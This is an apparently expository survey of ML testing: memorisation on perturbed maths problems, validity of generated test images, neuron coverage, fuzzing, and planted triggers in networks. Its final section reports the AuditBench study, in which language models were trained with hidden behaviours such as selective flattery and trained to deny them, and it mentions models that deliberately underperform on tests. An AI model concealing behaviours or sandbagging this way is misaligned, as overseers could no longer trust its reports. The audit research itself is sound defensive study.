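A model might memorise a method rather than an answer, and changing a problem's numbers would not reveal this. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes two edited versions of each of 279 hard competition problems. Both versions have new answers, but the original method solves only one of them. o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the versions where the method still worked and 78.5% on those where it did not. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, 62.0% and 39.4% respectively.

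Huang and colleagues made the problems in the last version harder, so the lower scores do not by themselves show that the models had memorised methods. The wrong answers are better evidence. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the edited version, the three speak in a set order, and consecutive speakers must sit next to each other. The second speaker must then sit in the middle, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

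Huang and colleagues read 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed 40% and 25% of them, respectively, to memorisation. With 20 errors, the 40% figure is compatible with a true share from about 19% to 64%, and the classification depends on the readers' judgement.

They also ran a more direct test by showing models the original problem and its solution before the harder version. This helped with some problems, but it also led models to fail others they had solved without it. For the large commercial models, the new failures equalled 18% to 40% of the number of problems they had originally got wrong. The edited problem was the same both times, so its difficulty cannot explain the new failures. Some may reflect ordinary variation between attempts, which repeated runs without the example would measure.

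### Results for models from 2026

The scores above for GPT-4o, o1-mini and the small open models are now mainly of historical interest. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Open models also did much worse on some alterations, some of which reduced Qwen3's accuracy to 0%.

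The models handled word substitutions fairly well. The open models had the most trouble with distorted text and visual encodings of the problem. A model that cannot recover the problem from distorted text will get it wrong even if it is good at mathematics. Asking it to write out the undistorted problem first would show whether it had failed at reading or at mathematics. The drop for Opus 4.6 also needs this kind of check, since that model handled clearly irrelevant additions without difficulty.

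### Separating memorisation from other causes

A lower score after an edit has several possible causes, and each needs its own control.

| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The model memorised the original | Make the same kind of edit to problems that were and were not in its training data |
| The sums are harder | Keep the numbers the same size, or let a computer do the sums |
| The wording or format is unfamiliar | Reword the problem without changing its answer, and vary the format of the prompt |
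| The edit is ambiguous | Ask people, before the test, whether another answer would be reasonable |
| The new answer key is wrong | Have someone else solve the edited problem without seeing the key |
| The problem needs a harder method | Measure people's accuracy on both versions, and test the model on unrelated problems that need the same method |

Długosz and colleagues used two of these controls on the eight models whose scores had changed. When the models wrote a short program for a computer to run, larger numbers no longer put them at a disadvantage. For the small model phi-2, this also removed the drop on the new versions, which suggests that phi-2 had trouble with arithmetic rather than with working out what to calculate. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. These five may have relied on wording learned in training,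 or they may have been unusually sensitive to format.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) combines rewording with small edits that change the answer. A model that works the problem out should change its answer only when the meaning changes. A model that remembers the original should tend to repeat the old answer even then, and may fail when only the wording changes. Huang and colleagues found that, for most models, repeats of the old answer made up less than 10% of the errors on the harder versions. Simple recall of answers therefore explains few of those errors, though a model can also reach a different wrong answer by misusing a remembered method.

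The clearest case of memorisation in their results is an older model, MetaMath-13B. Of the 279 original problems, 164 came from the part of the dataset intended for training and 115 from the part reserved for testing. MetaMath-13B solved 32.3% of the training problems and 5.2% of the test problems. After edits that left the method unchanged, it solved 7.3% and 7.8%. The rise on the test problems suggests that the edits did not simply make the problems harder. The model's advantage on the training problems disappeared when their details changed, so it had probably memorised much of what it seemed able to solve. o1-mini showed no sign of memorisation in the same comparison, because its scores on both groups stayed between 93% and 98% after these edits.

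## Whether generated test inputs are valid

Editing a mathematics problem or a photograph can make its original answer or label wrong. Suppose a program alters a photograph of a castle under a cloudy sky until the building is a palace, but keeps the label "castle". The test will then fail a network that correctly answers "palace" from the building's shape, and pass one that answers "castle" because of the cloudy sky.

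### What makes a reported failure count

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task. Ordinary programs can reject unsuitable inputs, such as a negative number given to a square-root function, but an animal-photo classifier will label a picture of a car as an animal. A valid input need not be realistic, since a crudely edited photo of a dog may look unnatural but still be recognisable as a dog.

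An invalid input has no correct answer, so the network cannot get it wrong. A reported failure therefore counts only if people recognise the input as part of the task and give it the label the tester expected. This is the oracle problem again, and methods for generating test images address it in three ways.

- Pixel methods start from a labelled image and assume that small changes keep its label.
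- Generative methods edit the numbers from which a generative model draws an image. They rely on the model having learned what images in the task look like, and they take the label from the starting image or from the class they asked the model to draw.
- Model-based methods turn the image into a simpler description, such as the curves that make up a handwritten digit. They move the curves slightly and draw the digit again.

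### Five generators judged by people

Riccio and Tonella tested these assumptions on five tools. DeepXplore changes the lighting or adds patches to an image, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations (Dunn and colleagues' method) change values inside a generative model. DeepJanus redraws digits from curves.

Each tool produced 100 misclassified images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 100 of house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN). All but DeepJanus also produced 20 ImageNet images. The expected label was "5" for the digits and house numbers, and "pizza" for ImageNet. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people online. Two of them looked at each image, and each person either chose a class or said that the image did not belong to the task. The researchers discarded images when the two disagreed about validity, which happened for 27% of the house numbers.

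In the table, "valid" is the share of the remaining images that people recognised, and "label kept" is the share of valid images that still had the expected label.

| Tool | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
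| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

At least 96% of DLFuzz's images were valid on every dataset. Sinvad's house-number images were 90% valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a five. Across the five tools, 38% of the valid house-number images kept their label.

These percentages mean that most of the reported failures on house numbers were not confirmed errors. The two judges agreed that 67 of Sinvad's 100 images were valid, but only about six of those had kept their label. By the same calculation, DLFuzz had about 35 confirmed errors and DeepXplore about 41. DeepXplore had the most on this dataset, although more of its images were unrecognisable than DLFuzz's.

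False alarms are common partly because the tools keep only images that change the network's answer. Suppose that an edit changes the correct label 5% of the time, and that the network is right on 99% of all edited images. In 1,000 edits, about 50 change the correct label. The network nearly always gives the new label, and the tool wrongly records a failure. The other 950 edits produce about ten real errors. About five in six reported failures are therefore false, even though 95% of the edits kept the correct label. This proportion rises as the network becomes more accurate. Riccio and Tonella found a similar pattern in an earlier study, where failure-inducing images were more likely to be invalid if the network was good.

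The samples are too small for some of the comparisons. Sinvad's 83% on ImageNet is five valid images out of six, so the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. Even when all 20 images in a sample are valid, the true invalid rate could still be 14%. The difference between Sinvad and DLFuzz on house numbers is much larger than chance would explain, but it comes from a single digit, and other digits may be harder or easier to turn into something else.

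The low figures for house numbers may also be partly due to the original photographs, which are small and blurred and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits. The surveys included no unedited house numbers, so they did not measure how often people fail to read a "5" in the originals. This matters most for DLFuzz, because it is surprising that faint noise would change what people see in half of the images. The noise may also have built up, because DLFuzz limits each step of its search but not the total change.

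### Automatic validators

Asking people about every image is slow, so researchers have built programs to check them. Riccio and Tonella tested two, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. A VAE trained on the classifier's training images reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the validator rejects an image if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. DAIV sets its threshold by comparing the training data with images from another task, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. SelfOracle sets a threshold that should reject only 0.01% of ordinary images.

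The two validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average. However, people accepted most of the images, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with them about 88% of the time. In total, the published counts include 95 images that people judged invalid, of which DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle rejected 29. DAIV also rejected 216 images that people considered valid, and SelfOracle rejected 107. On handwritten digits and ImageNet, neither validator rejected any of the invalid images.

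Both validators measure how closely an image resembles the training data. They don't check whether a person can label the image or whether its label has changed. MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so faint noise there makes an image less like the VAE's training data without making it harder to read. ImageNet is so varied that the VAEs could reconstruct even a meaningless patchwork.

In an earlier paper, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) reported that 42% of the images from three test generators were invalid, on average over eight digit and house-number classifiers. They used their own tool, DAIV, rather than people to judge validity. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the human judges agreed on 99 handwritten digits from DLFuzz and accepted all of them, but DAIV rejected 59. The 42% figure therefore probably overestimates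 the share of images that people would reject.

Dola and colleagues also modified DeepXplore's search to find images that were both misclassified and easy for the VAE to reconstruct. This produced 5.6 times as many valid images for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. They used the same VAE to guide the search and to decide which images were valid, so the gain doesn't show that people would find more of the images readable.

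### Newer generative models

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared VAEs, diffusion models, and generative adversarial networks (GANs) under one search procedure. GANs learn to generate images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The search makes 25 variants of the numbers from which a model generates an image and keeps the ten that bring the classifier closest to an error. It then combines and alters those ten to make new variants, for up to 250 rounds.

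The researchers started from 100 images per model and task, and 364 people judged the results, with two people judging each image. For each task, the table shows the model with the most confirmed errors when the search began with large steps. An image counts as valid only if both judges considered it valid.

| Task | Model | Reported failures | Valid | Valid, with label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
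| Handwritten digits | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| House numbers | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Even the best generator for each task produced many false alarms, and the rate of false alarms differed widely between two classes of the same dataset. Diffusion models did best on the richer photographs but poorly on handwritten digits, where only 12 of their 87 reported failures passed both checks.

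Larger starting steps led to failures sooner, and Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that they made images less valid or changed more labels. This is weak evidence that the size of a change does not matter, because the search doubles its step whenever it stops making progress, so a search that starts small can end with large changes. In one case, diffusion models on house numbers, the share of valid images that kept their label fell from 58% to 18% with larger steps.

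Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, controlled the images' variety directly. If w is the list of numbers behind a GAN's image and w̄ is the average list, they replaced w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

A ψ of 1 leaves the image unchanged, and smaller values pull it towards the average, which makes images more typical and less varied. For each setting, two people judged whether 25 misclassified digits were valid examples of their original classes. They accepted 11 at ψ = 1 and 20 at ψ = 0.6, while a measure of visual variety among the accepted images fell from 0.194 to 0.152. With 25 images per setting, the increase in accepted images is unlikely to be chance, but the best value of ψ is uncertain.

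### Reach against label preservation

Small perturbations usually preserve an image's label, but they explore very little because the new image stays close to the original. A generative model can make larger changes, such as clearing the sky over a castle, but it may also replace the castle with a palace, which makes the label wrong. In Riccio and Tonella's results for handwritten digits, DLFuzz, which uses small perturbations, preserved 99% of labels, while the two generative tools preserved 54% and 58%.

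The trade-off is a tendency with exceptions. Feature Perturbations kept the label on all 20 of its pizza images, while DLFuzz lost the label on half of its house numbers. DeepJanus visibly reshapes handwritten digits and still kept 93% of their labels. It did far worse on house numbers, where its curves captured only the outlines and the results were black and white. A large edit can be fairly safe if the tool represents what defines the class separately from the rest of the image. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad did badly on house numbers partly because it lets the generative model's internal values go outside the range seen in training, which Feature Perturbations prevents.

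A tester can also combine the two approaches. Riccio and Tonella propose generating new images with a generative model, filtering out the invalid ones, and using the rest as starting points for small perturbations. If people label those starting images, the tester can try new kinds of images without relying on the generator's labels. Another option is to limit each large edit to one feature and have an AI model check the label, as Detect does.

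### Neuron coverage

A tester who accepts some lost labels in return for reach needs a way to measure reach. In ordinary software, a test cannot expose a fault in a line of code that it never runs, so developers measure the share of lines that their tests run. A neural network runs much the same code whatever its input. *DeepXplore* (2017), the paper that introduced the tool, therefore proposed counting neurons instead:

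neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input) ÷ (all neurons)

If a network has six neurons and the tests bring four of them above 0 but only one above 0.75, neuron coverage is 67% at a threshold of t = 0 and 17% at t = 0.75. The 10,000 MNIST test images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in *DeepXplore*'s three digit classifiers, so it seemed that generated images could cover more.

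The threshold has a large effect. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100%, and calls the measure too coarse. Later versions are finer. For example, k-multisection coverage, described in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach.

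Full coverage can still miss a shortcut. Suppose a network has one neuron each for castles, palaces, cloudy skies and clear skies. A castle under a cloudy sky and a palace under a clear sky activate all four, so two ordinary photographs give 100% coverage without testing any exception to this pairing. A measure that counts combinations of neurons would also require a castle under a clear sky. But real networks have thousands of neurons, few of which represent such clear concepts, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable.

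Invalid inputs can raise coverage too. In one example from Dola and colleagues, the first 100 valid images generated by DeepXplore activated 36 of the 52 neurons in a small network, and adding the first 100 invalid images raised the total to 42. A search that rewards coverage may therefore favour images that nobody can label.

### Whether coverage tracks faults

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising coverage improves a set of tests. They took PGD and another small-perturbation attack and added a term that rewards spreading activity evenly over a layer's neurons. By varying the weight of this term, they produced 2,095 sets of 100 images for six networks that classified images and two that steered a car.

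They then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that caused an error. Most were weak, 33 were negative, and only two were strong and positive. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher. In a separate test, they perturbed 300 images of digits, 30 of each digit, to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of them as an 8, a digit that activates many neurons even without perturbation, so its answers were less varied than before despite the higher coverage.

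*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for earlier, more favourable results. Tools such as DeepXplore search for errors and for coverage at the same time, so the faults they find probably come from the search for errors.

Supporters of coverage can reply that it measures how thorough a set of tests is, not how many errors the tests find. *DeepXplore* found that pursuing coverage made the generated images more diverse. The experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues also puts coverage at a disadvantage in two ways. The added term competes with the attack, whose average success rate fell from 65% to 35% as the term's weight grew, so part of the negative correlation may arise because the search has two aims. Their measure also counts every changed answer as a defect, so 60 images that expose one fault score higher than 30 images that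 expose ten. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that coverage is useless. Their results are good evidence against using coverage as a target, but weaker evidence about whether it helps testers find different kinds of fault.

### Fuzzing guided by coverage

Coverage is still widely used to guide fuzzing, in which a program generates many altered inputs and checks for failures. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) describes the usual procedure for image classifiers.

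1. Put correctly classified images in a queue.
2. Choose one and alter it, for example by adding fog, blur or a change of brightness.
3. If the network's answer is now wrong, save the image as a failure.
4. If the answer is still right but coverage has increased, add the altered image to the queue. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat, in their case up to 15,000 times.

One fuzzing study tested every combination of seven coverage measures and three ways of choosing from the queue on four datasets, or 84 set-ups in all. The measures led to similar results, and fuzzing to raise one usually raised the others nearly as much as targeting them directly did. However, a run took 52 hours on average with k-multisection coverage, but about two hours with a measure of how far an image's internal representation lies from the average for its class.

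The choice of starting images mattered more. TensorFuzz, an older method, obtained failures from only 7% of the available images. A new method, which limits how often the program can alter images derived from the same starting image, obtained them from 78%. Vekariya and colleagues then retrained networks on the failures. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, accuracy on new fuzzed images rose by about 24 percentage points with TensorFuzz and 84 with the new method. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 43 points with TensorFuzz and rose by 3 with the new method.

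This supports using fuzzing in practice but does little to defend neuron coverage. All 84 set-ups used some measure of coverage, so the study cannot show whether fuzzing would have done worse without one. Seven very different measures gave similar results, which is also consistent with coverage contributing almost nothing. More elaborate measures have not settled the matter either. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) critically reviews one that accounts for the distribution of neurons' outputs. According to Vekariya and colleagues, that review found that the score can change substantially with the order of the test images.

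The gains from retraining were measured on new fuzzed images made with the same kinds of alteration as the training images, so the networks may have learned to cope with fog and blur without giving up any shortcut. Vekariya and colleagues deliberately set no strict limit on how far an image could change, because fog or a change in lighting alters every pixel. Heavy enough fog can hide a traffic sign completely, yet the altered image keeps its original label. The researchers published a validity assessment of sampled images with their data, but their accuracy figures use the original label for all 1.5 million failures. To correct such a figure, people could check a random sample of 400 failures, which is enough to estimate the share of real errors to within about five percentage points.

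## Comparisons on networks with planted rules

A tester who explains a network's failure usually cannot check the explanation, because nobody knows which rule the network learned. Researchers therefore plant a rule, which means deliberately training it into a network, and then see which methods help testers find it. A complete experiment has five steps.

1. Choose a rule and build training data that reward it, for example by labelling every building under a cloudy sky "castle".
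2. Check that the network follows the rule even where it gives the wrong answer, as it does for palaces under cloud.
3. Have testers who don't know the rule examine the network, using one method each.
4. Compare their findings with the rule.
5. Repeat the test on a network without the planted rule, to see how often the method points to that rule anyway.

Most of the experiments below leave out at least one of these steps, which affects how far their scores can be trusted.

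### Eight faults in image classifiers

Dunn and colleagues planted eight rules in image classifiers, including the one about castles and the sky. For each rule, they fine-tuned a trained classifier on several hundred photographs whose labels followed the rule, including some deliberately wrong labels. They then tested it on two sets of held-out photographs. If the classifier had learned the rule, it should do well on the set that followed the rule and badly on the set that reversed it.

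Dunn and colleagues made 200 test images for each network with the same kind of search inside BigGAN as in their earlier work, this time changing only the first six layers. A search might start from a generated palace that the network classifies correctly and stop when the network classifies the image as a castle with high confidence. They compared the images before and after, and counted the tests in which the planted feature had visibly changed in the direction the rule predicts. In this example, the sky should have become cloudier.

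| Planted rule | Tests showing the rule, first class to second | Second class to first |
|---|---|---|
| Alp if the colours are strong, volcano if they are weak | 94% | 88% |
| Palace if the sky is clear, castle if it is cloudy | 67% | 73% |
| Wolf if on snow, husky if on grass | 68% | 36% |
| Orange if there are leaves, lemon if there are none | 69% | 11% |
| Screen if switched on, monitor if switched off | 48% | 32% |
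| German shepherd if the tongue is in, golden retriever if it is out | 25% | 34% |
| Screwdriver if it slopes down, ballpoint pen if it slopes up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug if the handle is on the right, cup if it is on the left | 15% | 16% |

Dunn and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low figures. The generator may be bad at making the change. The search often removed the leaves around an orange but seldom added leaves to a lemon, probably because BigGAN rarely draws lemons with leaves. The network may also have learned a related feature instead of the intended one. The check on held-out photographs cannot rule this out, since a network that responded to the brightness of snow instead of the snow itself would also pass.

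The table has no baseline. Turning an alp into a volcano might weaken the colours whatever rule the network follows, because photographs of volcanoes tend to be duller. Running the same search on a network without the planted rule would show how often such changes happen anyway. The baseline matters most for the mugs, where the handle changed sides in only about one test in six. Dunn and colleagues also judged the images themselves and knew which feature to look for. A tester who did not know would probably notice the sky when it changes in 70% of the images, but could easily overlook the handle among the other differences.

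They argue that existing methods, including pixel perturbations, would score 0% on these faults, but they did not measure this. Their score counts visible changes to the planted feature, such as added clouds, so pixel perturbations too small to see score zero by definition. A tester might still learn something from these perturbations, for example if the most damaging changes were concentrated in the sky, but they did not test for this.

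### Whether semantic tests find different faults

Two methods can produce different images and still expose the same fault. To check for this, Dunn and colleagues made tests for two ordinary classifiers, EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet-50, and ran the tests on two ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained adversarially. If the semantic tests exposed the same faults as the pixel tests, adversarial training should help about equally with both.

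| Tests | Correct, first adversarially trained network | Correct, second |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel tests made for EfficientNet | 56% | 53% |
| Semantic tests made for EfficientNet | 27% | 24% |
| Pixel tests made for ResNet-50 | 36% | 32% |
| Semantic tests made for ResNet-50 | 25% | 22% |

On the tests made for EfficientNet, the adversarially trained networks did about twice as well with pixel perturbations as with semantic ones. The gap was much smaller on the tests made for ResNet-50. Dunn and colleagues think those pixel tests transferred better because all three networks share a design.

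Part of each gap comes from wrong labels. In the group's earlier experiments, people judged that about 80% of the semantic tests still showed their original class, so even a perfect network would score only about 80% on them. Dividing the semantic scores by 0.8 raises them to 34% and 30% for EfficientNet, and to 31% and 28% for ResNet-50. This leaves a gap with the pixel tests of more than 20 points for EfficientNet, but only about five for ResNet-50.

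The adversarially trained networks' accuracy on the unaltered generated images is also missing. If it is low, some of their errors on the semantic tests have nothing to do with the alterations. The EfficientNet result is fairly good evidence that semantic tests find faults that adversarial training doesn't repair, and the ResNet-50 result adds little.

### Twelve triggers and a thousand participants

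Dunn and colleagues knew what they were looking for, but in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) asked people who did not. The researchers planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50, each a feature that makes the network give a particular wrong answer. For each trigger, between one in 3,000 and one in 1,500 training images carried the trigger and its wrong label. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

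| Type of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers of this type worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch pasted into the picture | Smiley face, "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole picture | Elephant skin, "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object that is naturally in the picture | Fork, "cicada" | 31–43% |

The study compared nine methods that create images to show what makes a network give a particular answer. Some optimise a picture to activate one neuron as strongly as possible. Others optimise a patch that causes the wrong answer when pasted into many photographs. The most successful of these use an image generator to make the patch, so that it tends to look like a real object. One new method, SNAFUE, searches a large collection of real photographs for those that the network represents most like the optimised patches.

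A hundred people judged each of the nine methods. For each trigger, they saw the method's ten best images and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another hundred people saw the images from all nine methods together. Casper, Yun and colleagues reported in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) that participants chose correctly 49% of the time with the best method. If they guessed at random whenever they did not recognise the trigger, they recognised it about 42% of the time.

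No method succeeded with the style triggers. Methods that displayed neurons inside the network did worse than methods that displayed the output neuron for the wrong answer, perhaps because the network detects a trigger by a pattern of activity across many neurons. Showing people all the images together gave the best result overall, but not by a statistically significant margin.

The best methods in this comparison are adversarial, in that they use the network's gradient to search for something that makes it fail. Unlike PGD, they produce a patch large enough to see and, in most cases, make it resemble something people can name. None of the nine methods used imperceptible perturbations, so the results don't show how PGD would have done. PGD could easily make the network answer "cicada", but there is no reason to expect its perturbation to look like a fork.

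The study also left out random sampling followed by inspection, which might have worked well for the object triggers. The researchers relabelled about one training photograph in 1,500 because it contained a fork. If forks are equally common in new photographs, a test set of 50,000 would include about 33 photographs with forks, and the network would classify about ten of these as cicadas. Someone looking through the photographs misclassified as cicadas might well notice the forks. The same procedure would almost certainly miss the smiley patch, because ordinary photographs don't contain it.

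The participants had an easier task than a real tester because they knew that a trigger existed and had the right answer in front of them. The researchers had also specified which of the 1,000 classes each method should investigate.

### Heatmaps on images that contain the trigger

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 tools that make heatmaps of the pixels behind a network's answer. They gave these tools a large advantage by applying them to images that already contained a patch trigger. A good heatmap should highlight the patch. They measured the correlation between each heatmap and the patch's true position on 100 images, for a ResNet-50 and an older design, VGG-19. Their baseline was an edge detector, which does not use the network at all.

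Of the tools tested, only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the network's answer changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five others did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

The measure is somewhat strict, because a heatmap that highlights only the middle of the smiley face correlates poorly with the whole patch, even though a person would still look in the right place. Even so, the result is a reason to test a heatmap further before relying on it, for example with edits like those that confirmed the role of the tag in the horse photographs.

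### Four secret triggers

The same ResNet-50 contained four more object triggers, which Casper and colleagues kept secret and used in a competition in 2024. Entrants knew the wrong answer each trigger produced and could use any method to search for the trigger. Five teams submitted guesses.

| Method | Spoon, "lawn mower" | Carrot, "drum" | Chair, "coho salmon" | Potted plant, "punching bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
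| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |

Two of the five entries, RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs, identified all four planted rules. RFLA-Gen2 trains an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong answer. TextCAVs starts with a list of words instead of generating images. It uses CLIP to turn each word into a direction in the network's internal activity, then uses the gradient to calculate how strongly moving in that direction would raise the score for a class such as "drum".

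The task is probably hard because a search for whatever makes the network label an image "drum" will find the ordinary features of drums as well as the planted one. The wrong guesses fit this explanation, since boxing gloves go with punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. Both winning entries dealt with the ordinary features by comparing the network with one that had no planted triggers. TextCAVs, for example, ranked words by how much more sensitive the tampered network was to them than a standard network trained on ImageNet was. A tester looking for a natural shortcut seldom has such a network to compare against, because a standard network trained on the same photographs will probably have learned the shortcut too.

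RFLA-Gen2 also set a new record on the original 12 triggers. Across the 2023 study and the competition, several methods helped people find patch and object triggers, but the style triggers remained undiscovered. Texture strongly influenced the answers of ImageNet networks in the experiments described earlier, so a method that misses changes in style may miss an important kind of natural rule.

### Ten random questions to a language model

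A rule planted in a language model can be a precise formula, which allows a stricter test of whether the tester can predict the model's answers to new inputs. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) planted rules in 720 copies of a small model. Each input lists ten fields, such as the price or colour of a car, and the model answers yes or no. The planted rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. In one example, a path to "yes" requires low oversight, logging switched off and a risk estimate above 70.

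GPT-5.1 received ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answers and proposed a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to 90 new inputs. In some trials, GPT-5.1 also received the output of one tool that examines the model's internal workings. The table gives the share of correct predictions for models not trained to explain themselves.

| Evidence | 1 field | 2 fields | 3 fields | 4 fields | Average |
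|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random examples | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 75.0% |
| The examples and the gradient for each field | 96.6% | 87.7% | 68.5% | 58.6% | 77.9% |
| The examples and relevance patching | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% | 79.7% |
| The examples and the logit lens | 94.6% | 82.8% | 64.6% | 56.6% | 74.6% |
| The examples, analysed by a program that assumes a decision tree | 97.3% | 86.6% | 66.2% | 58.2% | 77.1% |

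Ten random examples were nearly enough for rules with one field but of little use for rules with four. A tree that tests four fields has 16 endpoints, so ten examples must miss at least six of them. The models answer "yes" between 40% and 60% of the time, so 57% is close to what a tester could get by always giving the more common answer. Zhong and colleagues did not let the testers choose their own questions, but suggest allowing it as the next step. A tester who could change one field at a time could run the controlled experiment that semantic perturbations provide.

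Gradients and relevance patching, a related method, helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. Relevance patching raised the score for naming the relevant fields and no others from 61.6% to 78.4%. The gradient is the same quantity that PGD follows. It helps identify a rule here because the fields already have names, whereas nobody has divided the pixels of a photograph into named features. The tester can add up the gradient over the words that describe the car's price and see that the price matters.

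The logit lens translates a model's internal state into the words it seems about to produce. Scores with the logit lens and the other internal tools that do not rely mainly on gradients were within about two points of scores with the ten examples alone. These tools mostly showed which fields the input contained, whether or not the rule used them. In the last row of the table, a program that knew the rule was a decision tree did almost as well with only the ten examples as GPT-5.1 did with gradients.

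Zhong and colleagues trained other copies to explain their answers. When the explanations were true, asking for them raised accuracy to 81.8%, higher than with any internal tool. When the explanations described a false rule, accuracy fell to 73.1%, slightly below the 75.0% reached with the examples alone.

### Auditing language models for hidden behaviours

Testers of large language models usually look for a tendency they can describe in words, such as flattering the user. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 such behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each model on either conversations that demonstrate one behaviour or documents that describe it, then trained it in one of two ways not to admit to the behaviour. The combinations gave 56 models.

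The tester was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and in most trials had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many prompts written by another model | 58.0% |
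| User sampling, with many prompts written by another model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many prompts written by another model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the model continue a plain text, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces it to start its answer with chosen words. All three helped only when another model supplied many varied prompts. In two-thirds of the trials where the agent had to write its own prompts, it never used text completion.

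One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and to treat everyone else normally. Chatting rarely exposed it, because the agent had no reason to pretend to work for Anthropic. With user sampling, the model itself wrote the user messages, and it produced an input the agent would not have thought of: messages from users who said they worked there. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. The agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion just by chatting, because they appear in ordinary answers.

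The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Text completion with many prompts succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the models had learned the behaviour from documents. This may be partly because completing a text resembles that kind of training, so the model reproduces the documents. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess, no tool improved on chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

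A tool can help an agent find one behavior and distract it from another. With Petri's records, the agent found in 41 of 64 audits that a model deferred to users who were wrong, compared with 17 without them. But with the same records it found a planted concern for animals in only 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 when it could only chat. It relied on the records and asked the model fewer questions itself.

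Other audits have had mixed success. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two earlier contests. In one, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. In the other, questioning alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours.

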